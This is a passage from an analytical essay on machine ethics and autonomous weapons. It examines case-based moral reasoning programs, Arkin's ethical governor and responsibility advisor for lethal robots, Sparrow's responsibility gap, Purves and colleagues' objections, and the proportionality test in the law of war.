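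An invented example shows how this could happen. A shop accepts returns within "about a month", and a customer brings back headphones after 34 days. The model sees that the shop approved a return after 31 days. The word "approved" favours another approval, but 34 days looks late beside 31, which is a reason to refuse. A good judge would consider both the outcome and the facts, and might distinguish the earlier case because that return came sooner. A model that mostly copies the outcome will also copy a clerk's mistake, which is the main risk named in the study.

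### Cases unlike any before

Past outcomes also had more influence when the cases were more alike. For DeepSeek, the effect was tens of points when the precedents were close variants of the request, and much smaller when they were variants of a different request under the same policy. That may be sensible caution, but it means that success with near-copies is weak evidence of how a model would use precedents in a really new case.

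*Moral Decision-Making by Analogy* reports an older experiment at Northwestern University that compared several ways for a program to solve moral dilemmas from earlier ones, using the cases themselves, generalisations drawn from them, or both. Every method was likely to find the right answer if the training set contained even one matching case, but none was likely to without one. So even when the program generalised from the cases, it still needed a precedent that resembled the new dilemma.

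The usual tests can miss this problem because the test cases come from the same source as the training cases. Delphi scored 92.8% on sentences from the collection it was trained on, and Guarini's test cases reused phrases from his training set. In *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling*, Fitzgerald (2024) tested classifiers trained on a collection of short moral stories that was also a source of Delphi's data. The classifiers did substantially worse on contrast sets, which are slightly altered versions of existing test items. Guarini had also used contrast cases, but Fitzgerald used them as a test. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the ethical competence of language models and found that most check whether a model matches human judgements on carefully chosen scenarios. They doubt that this is enough for models that advise people or act by themselves.

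Sometimes a new case requires a concept that the learner doesn't have. Guarini asks how his network would compare a rape and an enslavement. The two descriptions share no phrases, so the network would find no similarity beyond the verdict. A person who has learned the concept of autonomy sees at once that both acts violate it, and may then see many older cases differently. To do the same, the network would need new training on redescribed cases and another system to detect when a case involves autonomy. A language model already has the word "autonomy", but may still miss a violation that nobody has labelled.

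A designer could at least have a machine stop and ask for help when a new case is far from every case it has been given, as measured, for example, by the Mahalanobis distance. But the description may leave out the fact that makes the case unusual, as with Sam's stolen book, and then the machine will not ask.

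## Why Arkin kept case-based reasoning out of the firing decision

A robot childminder can ask a parent about a case that its precedents don't settle. Ronald Arkin was designing robots that would use lethal force on their own, sometimes when nobody could answer their questions in time. He therefore needed a safe default, which was to hold fire unless the robot had explicit grounds to shoot.

Communications of the ACM reports that Arkin proposed the work in 2006 to the US Army Research Office, which gave him a three-year grant of $300,000, though he called it a "hard sell" and it wasn't clear that the Defense Department would ever use the system. He set out the design in a 2007 Georgia Tech report, *Governing Lethal Behavior*, which Schneier (2008), in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, called fascinating and long, at 117 pages. A book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*,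 followed in 2009. Routledge advertises it with Arkin's hypothesis that intelligent robots can behave more ethically in battle than humans currently can.

### Rules that already exist

Arkin thought that a military robot, unlike W.D., didn't need to learn from cases how to balance duties. Treaties already state whom and what an army may not attack, and commanders issue rules of engagement for each mission. A robot that obeys both doesn't need a general moral theory or a way to work one out. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, accept that this builds a particular morality into the robot, which they take from international conventions.

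The argument also depends on the claim that a robot would follow the rules better than soldiers do. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin supports this with a survey of American soldiers and marines in Iraq, which the Army Surgeon General's office published in 2006. About 10% reported mistreating noncombatants, by hitting or kicking them or needlessly damaging their property, and 17% agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Angry soldiers were about twice as likely to mistreat people as calm ones. A robot doesn't get angry, and it doesn't have to protect itself, so it can wait when it is unsure of a target.

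These figures show that soldiers often break the rules, but they give little evidence of how robots would behave. Much of the survey concerns abuse and soldiers' willingness to report it, and a robot that never abuses anyone may still mistake a farmer for a fighter. Arkin writes that he is convinced robots can do better, but that it is too early to tell whether the project will succeed.

Arkin uses explicit constraints to determine whether the robot may fire during a mission. He reserves past cases for the responsibility advisor, the component that informs operators and commanders of their responsibility when they authorise a lethal system. The operator consults it before the mission, when there is time to read about earlier missions and what people thought of them.

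### When the robot may fire

Arkin's constraints are either prohibitions or obligations. The prohibitions come mainly from the law of war and hold on every mission, while the obligations come from the rules of engagement and say which targets this robot must attack on this mission. Let $K$ be the set of situations that the constraints cover, $P$ the prohibitions and $O$ the obligations. The robot has permission to fire in situation $S$ only if

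$$S\in K\ \wedge\ \neg\exists p\in P:\,p(S)\ \wedge\ \exists o\in O:\,o(S)$$

The weapon may fire only if the constraints cover the situation, no prohibition applies to the attack, and at least one obligation requires it.

The last condition rules out attacks that are merely permitted. Suppose the rules of engagement oblige the robot to attack enemy convoys in a marked zone, and it finds a single enemy truck there. The robot is not forbidden to attack the truck, but it is not obliged to either, so it leaves the truck alone. Arkin and colleagues argue that permission is not enough for a machine. If it may attack only what its orders require, the person who wrote and accepted each order can be asked about it afterwards.

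Unlike Ross's duties, these constraints don't compete. No number of obligations to attack can outweigh one prohibition.

A human operator can reverse the robot's decision. The design combines the robot's permission to fire with the operator's override by "exclusive or", so the weapon can fire if exactly one of the two is true. One operator can stop a robot that is about to fire without giving a reason. Overriding a robot's refusal to fire requires two authorised people to confirm separately, and the system reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues suggest that it may be wise to leave this option out, because the system could then err only by not firing.

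The "exclusive or" is dangerous if taken literally, because it lets the weapon fire whenever exactly one of the two conditions, the robot's permission or the operator's override, is on. If an operator sees a child near the target and overrides the robot's permission, both are on and the weapon can't fire. But if the robot then detects the child too and withdraws its permission, only the override is on, so the weapon can fire. Such a system would need separate commands for stopping and releasing the weapon.

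### A cemetery and a hospital

The ethical governor blocks or changes lethal actions that break the constraints. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapons. Arkin named it after the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the engine within safe limits. In *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, his final report to the Army, Arkin (2009) says that his group tested it on an unmanned aircraft in MissionLab, the group's simulation software.

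The prototype turns sensor readings and map data into short logical statements, for example that the target is inside the permitted zone or near a cultural landmark. A logic program checks these against the prohibitions and then the obligations. If the attack passes both checks, another part of the governor searches for a weapon and a release point that keep civilian harm within limits. This procedure runs each time the robot proposes a lethal action.

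In one scenario, enemy soldiers have gathered for a funeral in a cemetery inside the permitted zone. The scenario is based on a 2006 news report that the US military had declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. The attack software proposes firing, but the governor detects that the target is near a cultural landmark, and the aircraft resumes its patrol.

The governor gets this right partly because someone had already classified the cemetery as a cultural landmark and chosen how close to it counts as "near". McLaren called this operationalization. The classification was needed because the coded prohibition protects cultural property, including historic monuments and buildings dedicated to religion, art or science, but doesn't mention cemeteries. Earlier decisions about which places deserve protection would have been useful to the person doing this work. Arkin's division between rules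 during the mission and advice before it leaves out an obvious use for cases, which is helping people write the constraints.

In the other scenario, a small enemy convoy has stopped between a hospital and an apartment building, with a taxi nearby. The convoy has a military necessity of 2 on a scale from 1 to 5. A table in the program sets how much collateral damage is acceptable at each level, using values invented for the demonstration.

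| Military necessity | Most collateral damage allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 or 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High |

The aircraft carries four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound bombs. The program tries the bombs first because they are the most effective weapon. It rejects every release point that would damage the hospital, because damaging hospitals is prohibited. It also rejects those that would damage the apartment building, because that would be too much harm for a target of this value. It then finds a point that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi, and permits the attack.

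The search stops at the first weapon that has an acceptable release point, so it never checks whether a missile would have spared the taxi. In the program's made-up statistics, a bomb can harm civilians up to 2,000 feet away and a missile only up to 20 feet. A bomb has a 90% chance of destroying the convoy and a missile 20%. If the shots are independent, four missiles have a $1-0.8^4$, or about 59%, chance of destroying it. Commanders would differ on which weapon to choose. In the program, the order in which it tries the weapons determines the choice, and an operator could read every constraint without learning this.

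For proportionality, however, the 2007 report names case-based reasoning as a candidate method for judging whether the expected harm is excessive. The prototype used the table instead. A case base could replace part of the table, constraining the robot as precedents constrain a court. If reviewers had judged one strike excessive, a strike on a less important target with more expected deaths would be excessive too, and the robot could refuse it without scoring the value of a life. (The next section takes up the harder question of what the law requires.) Such refusals would fit Arkin's default of not firing, but approvals by analogy would not, because the robot might fire on the basis of a past strike that resembled the new one only in its recorded features. Either use would let past cases influence whether the robot fires, so Arkin's exclusion of them was never quite complete.

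### Which reasons count against SIROCCO

Arkin assessed the earlier case-based programs in the 2007 report. He thought SIROCCO had little value for controlling a robot in real time but was promising for giving advice. He also discussed W.D. and its medical successor, MedEthEx, but gave neither a part in the decision to fire. Several reasons, some much stronger than others, could support these judgements.

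Computing speed is a weak reason for keeping case-based reasoning out of the firing decision. Even without SIROCCO's shortcuts, matching the apartment case against 650 stored cases would mean considering at most about 10.6 million combinations, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds or less. The governor also has to search over weapons and release points. Human reading speed matters far more, because nobody can read SIROCCO's list of provisions and opinions while a convoy is driving out of range.

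A person also has to write the facts in SIROCCO's restricted language before it can search. But the governor needs facts too, and a camera doesn't directly produce a statement like "target near cultural landmark". The governor's designers made the problem easier by fixing a short list of statements in advance. A case-based program could use the same list, so the objection applies to SIROCCO's rich descriptions, not to reasoning from cases.

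SIROCCO can't be used for the firing decision as it stands because it gives no verdict. But McLaren chose that design, and another designer could build a system that gives verdicts, as the Andersons did.

The lack of a military case base is a much stronger reason. Arkin had nothing like the engineering board's opinions, and his group took its case studies from the news. Records of war crimes trials would help only a little, because they mostly concern attacks that somebody thought were criminal. A robot would also need examples of lawful attacks and of decisions not to attack, and these seldom produce a reasoned public judgement. Newspapers did report the decision at the funeral, but that was unusual.

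W.D. needs fewer cases than SIROCCO, but it needs experts who agree on them. W.D. also learns, and Arkin and colleagues were wary of learning. They advised against using subsymbolic methods, such as neural networks, in any ethical component, and wanted no learned change to take effect during a mission. They accepted changes that an operator could inspect beforehand. These conditions don't exclude W.D. or MedEthEx, since anyone can read seven weights or four lines of rules, and training can stop before the mission begins. But an operator can read all of W.D.'s weights and still not see what they permit.

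### How a weighted sum trades protection away

Imagine an armed version of W.D. that has to choose between firing and holding fire. One of its duties is civilian immunity, the protection of civilians from deliberate attack. As in the original program, every duty has a level from −2 to +2 for each action, and all levels are whole numbers. Let $w_c$ be the weight of civilian immunity, let $w_j$ be the positive weights of the other duties, and let $\Delta$ be a duty's level for holding fire minus its level for firing. W.D. prefers to hold fire if

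$$w_c\,\Delta_c+\sum_j w_j\,\Delta_j>0$$

If firing is worse for civilian immunity, then $\Delta_c$ is at least 1, because the levels are whole numbers. Each of the other duties may favour firing by as much as 4, the distance from −2 to +2. In the worst case the left-hand side is therefore $w_c-4\sum_j w_j$, and the other duties can never outvote civilian immunity only if

$$w_c>4\sum_j w_j$$

A designer who hasn't done this calculation could easily set a weight too low. For example, she might give civilian immunity a weight of 10, completing the mission 2 and protecting friendly troops 1. This would seem safe because immunity weighs more than three times as much as the other two duties combined.

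| Action | Civilian immunity (weight 10) | Mission (weight 2) | Friendly troops (weight 1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | −1 | +2 | +2 | −4 |
| Hold fire | 0 | −2 | −2 | −6 |

W.D. recommends firing. If the attack were a severe violation, with a level of −2, firing would score −14 and the robot would hold fire. These weights protect a crowd but perhaps not one civilian, depending on how someone scores the two. To protect both reliably, the weight would have to be above 12, or above 24 with six other duties of weight 1 each.

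Even if a weight is high enough, later training can make it too low by changing the other weights. Suppose the designer finds the mistake and raises the weight of civilian immunity to 12.2. Later, a trainer corrects W.D.'s choice between two routes on which there are no civilians. The quick route scores +1 for the mission and −2 for friendly troops, and the safe route scores −2 and +2. W.D. picks the quick route because its weighted total is 0 and the safe route's is −2, but the trainer prefers the safe one. Under the simple correction rule used for Nina's gutters, the weight of the mission falls from 2 to 1.7 and the weight of friendly troops rises from 1 to 1.4. These add up to 3.1, so the weight of civilian immunity now has to be above 12.4, but it is still 12.2. In the situation in the table, the robot would now fire, whereas before this correction it would have held fire.

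The program could check the inequality after every correction and raise the weight when necessary. That would work, but the smallest difference in civilian immunity would then always determine the decision, and the duty would have become a prohibition expressed as a very large weight. It is simpler to write the prohibition directly, as Arkin does.

The designer would also have to choose carefully which duty gets absolute priority. If that duty covered every risk to civilians, including accidental harm, the robot could never attack the convoy beside the taxi. The law of war forbids deliberate attacks on civilians but allows some incidental harm, so only the ban on deliberate attacks needs absolute priority, while incidental harm needs to be weighed in some way. The governor has this structure, even if one disagrees with its table.

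MedEthEx's thresholds avoid the arithmetic, but adding one line to protect civilians would not be enough, because any other line could still recommend firing. Every such line would need a condition that firing is no worse for civilian immunity, and the learning method would include this condition only where the training cases required it. Somebody could add the condition by hand, but that would mean writing a prohibition again.

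Arkin's list of reasons why people kill civilians in war includes revenge and "utility", meaning that the killing helps the war effort. He writes that such thinking is alien to artificial intelligence and will probably remain so. He is right about revenge, but a machine with the weights in the table would attack a civilian because the attack helped the mission, without needing anything like a motive.

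### The library of past missions

Arkin wanted past cases used in the responsibility advisor. In the design, an operator planning a mission must look at each obligation that authorises lethal force, read why it is there, and accept it separately. The system also retrieves earlier missions by humans and robots, along with expert ethicists' judgements of them, and the operator must confirm that she has read and considered these judgements. Arkin and colleagues compare this to getting a second or third opinion before deciding whether to use the robot at all.

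This suits a program like SIROCCO. The operator has time to read and makes the decision herself, and reading about an earlier mission that went wrong may lead her to ask something she would have overlooked. She can ignore any poor match the program retrieves.

Arkin's group built less than this. Its 2009 paper calls the advisor "partially implemented" and describes a prototype that works in five steps:

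1. The user enters a name, a military ID number and the date of her last training, and a server checks them.
2. She chooses a mission from a list in what the paper calls a CBR library, short for case-based reasoning. A commander has already approved every mission on it.
3. The program uses features of the chosen mission to fetch its obligations and shows them one at a time. After each, it shows related case studies from the news, with the relevant laws of war and a relevance rating.
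4. It does the same for any prohibitions that have changed since her training.
5. She types her name to accept responsibility, and the program passes the constraints to the governor.

The prototype retrieved stored material about past events, but it is unclear whether it reasoned from cases. The user picks the mission from a menu. Arkin and colleagues don't say how the program matched the news stories to the obligations or who assigned the relevance ratings, and they give no measure of similarity between missions. Of the four steps in Aamodt and Plaza's standard cycle, the prototype shows only a form of retrieval. Arkin and colleagues list the recall of ethicists' verdicts, the feature closest to what McLaren built, among the design features, but they don't include it in their account of the prototype.

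Arkin's final report says the project completed all of its goals. This is fair, given that the report states those goals as surveying opinion and embedding an ethical code in a robot controller. The report lists separate papers on the governor, the advisor and a model of guilt that changes the robot's behaviour, but none on retrieving past cases.

One experimenter tested the advisor by playing a user who knew nothing about the system. In the cemetery mission, the advisor showed that he was obliged to fire on the targets but prohibited from firing near cultural property. The other mission came from the video "Apache Rules the Night", in which a helicopter crew fires on three insurgents planting a bomb, kills two, and is then told to kill the third, who is wounded. For this mission, the advisor showed the user's obligations towards prisoners under the laws of war.

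The test showed that the program displayed the right text. It couldn't show whether reading the text improves operators' decisions, and Arkin and colleagues said they were still running experiments on that. An operator who sees the same cemetery story before every flight may soon click "next" without reading it, and her typed name won't show that she skipped it.

### Telling fighters from civilians

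Critics can accept all of the governor's logic and still object that it assumes away the hardest part, discrimination. This is the requirement to distinguish combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects. The program represents it as a label with a degree of certainty, and if the certainty is above a threshold set for the mission, the governor treats the target as identified. Its constraints can't correct a wrong label. If the program classifies a wedding party as a muster of enemy soldiers, it applies the obligation to attack musters instead of the prohibition against attacking civilians.

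Arkin admits that accurate discrimination is one of several "daunting problems remaining", but he replies that machines will have advantages soldiers lack. They can combine many sensors, such as radar that works through walls, with intelligence from elsewhere. Since they needn't protect themselves, they can hold fire while they try to get a better look. They also need not be prone to "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe. Arkin mentions this tendency as a possible factor in the American warship *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

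Holding fire when uncertain helps only if the machine's confidence estimates are accurate, which is difficult to achieve when targets are rare. Suppose an aircraft's software classifies 1,000 groups of people, of which 20 are fighters. It recognises 19 of the 20 and mislabels 5% of the other 980, or 49 groups, as fighters. Of the 68 groups it labels as fighters, 49, or 72%, are civilians. A stricter threshold would reduce these errors but miss more fighters. To choose a sensible threshold, the designers have to know how common fighters are in the area, and that can change within a week.

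This objection applies to case-based reasoning as well as to rules. If SIROCCO were armed and its fact chronology contained the same label, it would retrieve sound precedents for attacking enemy soldiers.

### Situations the rules leave out

No treaty or set of orders anticipates everything. Arkin addresses this with his first firing condition, which requires the robot to hold fire if its constraints don't cover the situation. A gap in the rules then leads to a missed target rather than an innocent death, at least where nobody was relying on the robot for protection.

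The reply works if the robot can tell that it has met a gap. Suppose the constraints oblige it to attack enemy convoys, and one convoy is carrying wounded prisoners to a hospital. The convoy is in the zone and the software has identified it, so the obligation applies. If none of the program's statements describes who is inside a truck, the program cannot represent what makes this case exceptional, and the rules seem to cover it. A case-based program had the same problem with the stolen book.

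So silence works well only for gaps that somebody foresaw. Better descriptions would help both kinds of program. Reading past cases before a mission might also help, because a report of an earlier attack on a convoy full of prisoners would give the designers a reason to add the missing statement.

### Sparrow and the responsibility gap

In "Killer Robots", the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that a just war requires somebody to be responsible if a weapon commits what would be a war crime. If a fully autonomous robot kills prisoners, the programmer may not have been able to foresee it, and the officer who sent the robot did not control its choice. The robot made the choice, but punishing it would be meaningless. According to Arkin and colleagues, Sparrow thinks that holding the officer responsible anyway would be unjust to both the officer and the victims. He concludes that it is wrong to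 use such robots if nobody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths.

Arkin and his colleagues reply to Sparrow that armies already use weapons that apply lethal force with some autonomy, such as cruise missiles and the Phalanx gun that defends ships, and that these aren't generally considered unethical. They make an exception for anti-personnel mines, but attribute the problem to poor discrimination rather than a lack of responsibility. They also think Sparrow overlooks that the law of war could be built into the robot. Because its constraints are explicit, investigators can find out what information it treated as true and which rule it applied. Responsibility then falls on the people who designed, deployed and commanded it. Their responsibility advisor requires each of these people to accept a share beforehand, including the person who writes the rules of engagement and the person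 who translates them into code.

The comparison with existing weapons is the least convincing of these. A Phalanx gun shoots mainly at incoming missiles, and a cruise missile flies to a target that a person chose. Sparrow's argument concerns robots that choose whom to kill, and it gets stronger as they make more of that choice themselves.

Explicit constraints are a better answer, and a good reason to prefer Arkin's governor to a neural network trained on verdicts. If the robot attacks near a hospital because nobody entered the hospital on the map, investigators can trace the omission to a person. But the most likely errors are in perception, and those may not be traceable to anyone. For example, an officer reads and accepts the obligation to attack musters of enemy soldiers. The programmers tested the recognition software properly, and it was right nineteen times out of twenty, but this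 time it classifies a wedding as a muster. The officer's typed name proves that she accepted responsibility, but it doesn't settle Sparrow's question, which is whether it is fair to hold her responsible. The best defence of Arkin's position may be that she accepted a known risk, as commanders do with artillery, but that defence requires somebody to have measured the risk and told her what it is.

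Arkin and colleagues write that making responsibility explicit renders the problem "solvable". Elsewhere they write, more plausibly, that it would be naive to expect the advisor to solve all of it.

Arkin reports that in the project's initial opinion survey, respondents held soldiers most responsible, both for their own lethal errors and for those of robots under their direct control. They blamed robots least, yet 40% thought an autonomous robot would be responsible for its errors to a significant or very significant extent. The typical respondent was a man in his twenties or thirties who liked technology, and only 11% were women, so the results are weak evidence of what the public thinks. Still, they suggest that some people will blame the machine when no soldier is controlling it, although Sparrow argued that a machine can't be held responsible for anything.

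## The argument that killing needs judgement no machine has

Sparrow's objection applies after a robot has killed somebody it should have spared. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, object to any use of autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without further human intervention. One of their two arguments would apply even if the weapons always decided correctly. They thought that most objections to these weapons relied on defects that engineers might fix. If a robot's camera can't tell a rifle from a crutch, for example, that is a reason to wait for a better camera. They wanted objections that would hold for any machine anyone could build, and preferably wouldn't also rule out driverless cars.

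### Can anyone write judgement down?

Their first argument depends on whether people can codify moral judgement, which means reducing it to a complete list of principles. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if people can codify moral judgement.
2. People cannot codify moral judgement.
3. So a machine cannot exercise moral judgement.
4. Whoever decides to kill in war must exercise moral judgement.
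5. So a machine should not decide to kill in war.

The legal scholar John Danaher states the first three steps in *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), a post on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions. The fourth comes from just war theory, the tradition of thought about when war is justified and how people may fight it.

Purves and colleagues spend little time on the first premise, which they consider a fairly obvious fact about programming. A robot follows step-by-step instructions, so if no instructions capture moral judgement, the robot can't have it.

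Purves and colleagues support the second premise by citing Dancy, whose case against principles came up earlier, and John McDowell. McDowell argued in 1979 that however carefully somebody drew up a moral code, applying it mechanically would seem wrong in some cases. They also find support among philosophers who believe in principles. John Stuart Mill wrote that human affairs are too complicated for rules of conduct without exceptions. Brad Hooker, who thinks right acts are those that follow the best set of rules, says that working out whether a rule applies can take sensitivity and imagination.

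This wider support makes the premise harder to dismiss but also changes its meaning. McDowell denies that anyone could write a complete code, whereas Hooker's remark allows for a complete code that people need judgement to apply. The rule "Do not attack if the harm to civilians would be excessive" may well have no exceptions, but it is useless to a robot that can't tell what is excessive. McLaren noticed the same problem with the engineers' code, which led him to collect cases.

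One might object that this argument is as contingent as the ones about cameras, because its premises could be false. Purves and colleagues reply that their claims, if true, are true of every future machine. Danaher accepts the reply but doubts the claims. He finds it somewhat plausible that nobody can codify moral judgement, but he isn't certain, and he points out that predictions about what artificial intelligence can never do have often been wrong.

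### Machines that learn from cases

Danaher's more specific objection is that a programmer need not write the principles, but can have the machine infer its own from a large set of sample cases. Guarini's network learned this way, without anyone giving it a rule about killing.

Purves and colleagues could answer that a trained network is still a program, since its weights are a finite list of numbers and a computer does arithmetic with them. That is true, but it changes the meaning of "codify". If codifying means stating principles that a person could write down, the second premise has decent support but the first is false, because networks can learn to make distinctions that nobody has stated. If it means producing any finite program that gives the right verdicts, the first premise is true but the second loses its support. Dancy and McDowell argue that people can't state a complete set of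 moral rules, but they don't show that no arrangement of weights could match a good judge's verdicts. Dancy even mentioned neural networks as a possible model of how people manage without rules.

So the argument fails as stated. Purves and colleagues' fallback is that judgement may need something besides correct verdicts, such as consciousness, practical wisdom or the ability to adjust principles and intuitions to each other. They don't say which, and they think a programmed robot could have none of them. In a later paper, *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI* (2016), Jenkins and Purves call it plausible that robots will lack many of the capacities that people need for moral decisions, such as empathy. But if the missing capacity doesn't affect which targets the robot attacks, it is unclear why judgement in this sense should be a condition for using force. That question belongs to their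 other argument.

They also cite the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that formal rules could never reproduce the tacit knowledge in human skills. His separate doubt about neural networks is more useful against weapons that learn from cases. A network can learn all its training examples and still generalise from them differently than a person would. Dreyfus thought a network would generalise as people do only if it had something like human needs and a human body.

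Suppose a network learns from strikes that reviewers have approved or rejected. The reviewers approved strikes on a certain road at night and rejected them by day, because the road is full of people then. The network may learn that darkness makes a strike acceptable. One night there is a market on the road, and the network approves a strike that every reviewer would have rejected. The designers could add night markets to the training set, but only if they thought of them beforehand. Tests of moral classifiers on slightly altered cases, described earlier, suggest that this kind of failure is common.

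This is a good reason not to trust such a weapon now. But it concerns the reliability of particular systems, and better training could weaken it, so it is the kind of objection Purves and colleagues were trying to replace.

### Errors that are hard to foresee

Some defenders of autonomous weapons want them to learn. The philosopher Don Howard argues in *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* that Arkin's rules can't cover every battlefield situation. He and his colleagues would add neural networks that acquire habits of moral response, much as children do through their upbringing.

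According to Howard, Arkin himself objects that a trained network's competence is hidden in a black box, so the robot can't reconstruct a justification for its choice and the operator can't reliably predict what it will do. Howard answers that people are also somewhat unpredictable and, when pressed for reasons, produce rationalisations after the fact. He asks why anyone should demand more of robots, and mentions research on extracting rules and explanations from networks.

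Howard is right that soldiers' explanations are often unreliable, but unpredictable software can make many more errors at once than unpredictable soldiers are likely to. Suppose a given soldier has a 1% chance of misjudging some unusual situation, and a given network has the same chance. If 1,000 soldiers each face the situation and judge independently, about ten of them will get it wrong. If 1,000 aircraft carry copies of one network and receive the same inputs, there is a 99% chance that none gets it wrong and a 1% chance that all of them do. The average number of errors is ten in both cases, but all 1,000 aircraft could make the same error before anyone noticed.

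Soldiers share training and orders, so their errors aren't really independent, and an army can correct every copy of a network at once. Still, a commander who knows only the average error rate doesn't know how bad the worst day could be.

### Better than a soldier

In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin proposes that robots should follow the law of war better than human soldiers do without performing their missions worse. He doesn't claim that his robots would have moral judgement, and he writes that meeting this standard would not require reproducing "the full moral faculties of humans". He expects robots to meet it eventually in narrow, well-defined situations, "but not soon and not easily", and he supported a moratorium until the technology could meet international standards. He thinks there might be a moral duty to use robots if they turned out to protect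 civilians better.

Danaher illustrates the point with invented numbers. A soldier has sound moral judgement but is slow and makes mistakes about the facts, so he attacks the wrong target 20% of the time. A machine has no moral judgement but attacks the wrong target only 5% of the time. It is hard to justify the soldier's extra mistakes to their victims by appealing to his moral judgement.

Purves and colleagues distinguish three kinds of mistake: getting the facts wrong, making a bad moral judgement, and carrying out a good decision badly, for example too late. They concede that machines may do better on facts and execution. If a machine avoided enough of those mistakes, it could kill fewer innocent people than soldiers do, however poor its moral judgement was.

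The critics' best answer is that the machine's 5% error rate depends on the situations in which it was tested. Suppose it errs in 2% of ordinary situations and 60% of unusual ones, and only 5% of the test situations were unusual. Its overall error rate in the test is then about 5%. In a war where half the situations are unusual, the rate would be 31%, which is worse than the soldier's 20% if his rate stays the same. The comparison with soldiers is a fair standard, but an army can apply it only with data from conditions like those in which it will use the weapon.

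### The right verdict without a reason

Even if the data are good and the machine does better in the comparison, Purves and colleagues think there would still be a moral objection to using it, because it would not act for the right reasons.

They imagine a racist who longs to kill members of a certain ethnic group. His country enters a just war against an enemy drawn mainly from that group, so he enlists. He obeys every rule and kills only people a soldier may kill. Most of us would still object to sending him. They also imagine a sociopath who follows the same rules but is unmoved by any moral reason. Armies inevitably recruit a few such people by accident, but a policy of sending large numbers of them to war would be quite different. A machine resembles the sociopath because it can do what morality requires without responding to moral reasons.

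The argument depends on a theory of what it is to act for a reason. On one common view, a person acts for a reason when a desire and a belief together lead her to act. On another, which Purves and colleagues associate with T. M. Scanlon, she must see some consideration as counting in favour of the act. They deny that a machine has desires, beliefs or attitudes of this sort, and conclude that it doesn't act for reasons on either view.

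The reply that machines can learn from cases defeated the argument about codifying judgement, but it doesn't answer the right-reasons argument. If a machine can't take anything as a reason, learning from a million reviewed strikes won't change that.

It is less clear how much the argument proves. Just war theory traditionally requires a right intention for going to war, and Purves and colleagues controversially extend this requirement to individual acts of killing. One could reply that the relevant reasons are those of the commander who sends the machine, just as they are those of the person who fires an artillery shell. Purves and colleagues would answer that the machine, unlike a shell, chooses whom to kill.

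An ordinary landmine kills whoever steps on it. An improved mine might identify soldiers and spare children, but it would then choose its victims without acting for a reason, so their objection would apply to the improved mine and not to the ordinary one. They accept this awkward consequence, but add that the improved mine could still be better overall because it protects civilians. Similarly, they think a driverless car that has to choose whom to hit raises some of the same worry, but that most of its benefit comes from seeing better and reacting faster.

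Purves and colleagues think there is always a strong reason against letting a machine make life-or-death decisions, but that other reasons can outweigh it, for example if the machine makes far fewer mistakes than soldiers. They therefore don't defend an absolute ban. Their disagreement with Arkin is partly about how many lives a machine would have to save to outweigh the objection, and they don't give a number.

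Two of them later tried another explanation of why it matters what does the killing. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, acknowledge that critics have found it hard to say why being killed by a machine should be worse than being killed by a soldier. They propose that combatants give up their right not to be attacked only to other human beings, who can understand the value of a life. On this view, a robot wrongs even the enemy soldiers it kills. It's hard to know whether soldiers have accepted such terms, and conscripts may not have accepted any.

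### What a reasonable commander would expect

Proportionality is a good test of these arguments because the law leaves the decision to judgement. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated, but it doesn't define "excessive".

The international criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia explained how to apply this rule in its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. Under its test, an attack was disproportionate if a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Lawyers often speak of the "reasonable commander", a phrase that a committee advising the tribunal's prosecutor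 had used in its 2000 report on NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia.

The test depends on what a commander should have expected at the time of the attack. If she had good evidence that a warehouse was empty, her attack doesn't become disproportionate when a family is later found inside. But she can't defend herself by saying that she never looked at the surveillance pictures. And an attack can be unlawful even if, by luck, fewer civilians die than she should have expected.

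The Galić case included the shelling of a football tournament in the suburb of Dobrinja in June 1993. Soldiers were among the roughly 200 people present. The judges said that even if the attackers had been aiming at the soldiers, an attack on such a crowd, with many children in it, would clearly have been excessive.

A programmer might try to replace the commander's judgement with a formula. Let $D$ be the expected number of civilian deaths and $A$ the expected military advantage, and permit the attack only if

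$$D\le kA$$

Estimating $D$ is difficult, but armies do it routinely. But $A$ has no unit, and it changes with the rest of the campaign. Destroying a bridge may be worth a great deal the day before the enemy's tanks cross it and very little the day after. There is also no agreed value for $k$, the number of civilian lives that a unit of advantage is worth. The committee of 2000 thought that a human rights lawyer and an experienced commander were unlikely to assign the same relative values to military advantage and civilian harm, and that commanders with different backgrounds might also disagree.

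Armies do use numbers, but usually to determine who must approve a strike, not which strikes are excessive. The New York Times reported in 2003 that, during the invasion of Iraq, American commanders needed the defence secretary's approval for any air strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. They proposed more than 50 such strikes, and he approved them all.

The lack of a formula is a weaker objection than the critics might hope, because the legal standard allows a range of reasonable answers. A machine could comply without finding the one correct way to weigh lives against the destruction of a bridge, but it would have to avoid every attack that no reasonable commander would order. A cautious machine might manage this in many situations, for example by never attacking anything near a crowd.

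But the standard also requires a person whose expectations a court can examine. If a robot finds and weighs its own target, the officer who launched it an hour earlier did not know about that target. The court would have to consider whether she could reasonably have expected the robot's attacks to be proportionate. She could easily defend that expectation if she sent it against submarines in an empty stretch of sea, but if she sent it into a city, she would have to rely on the robot's ability to weigh each attack.

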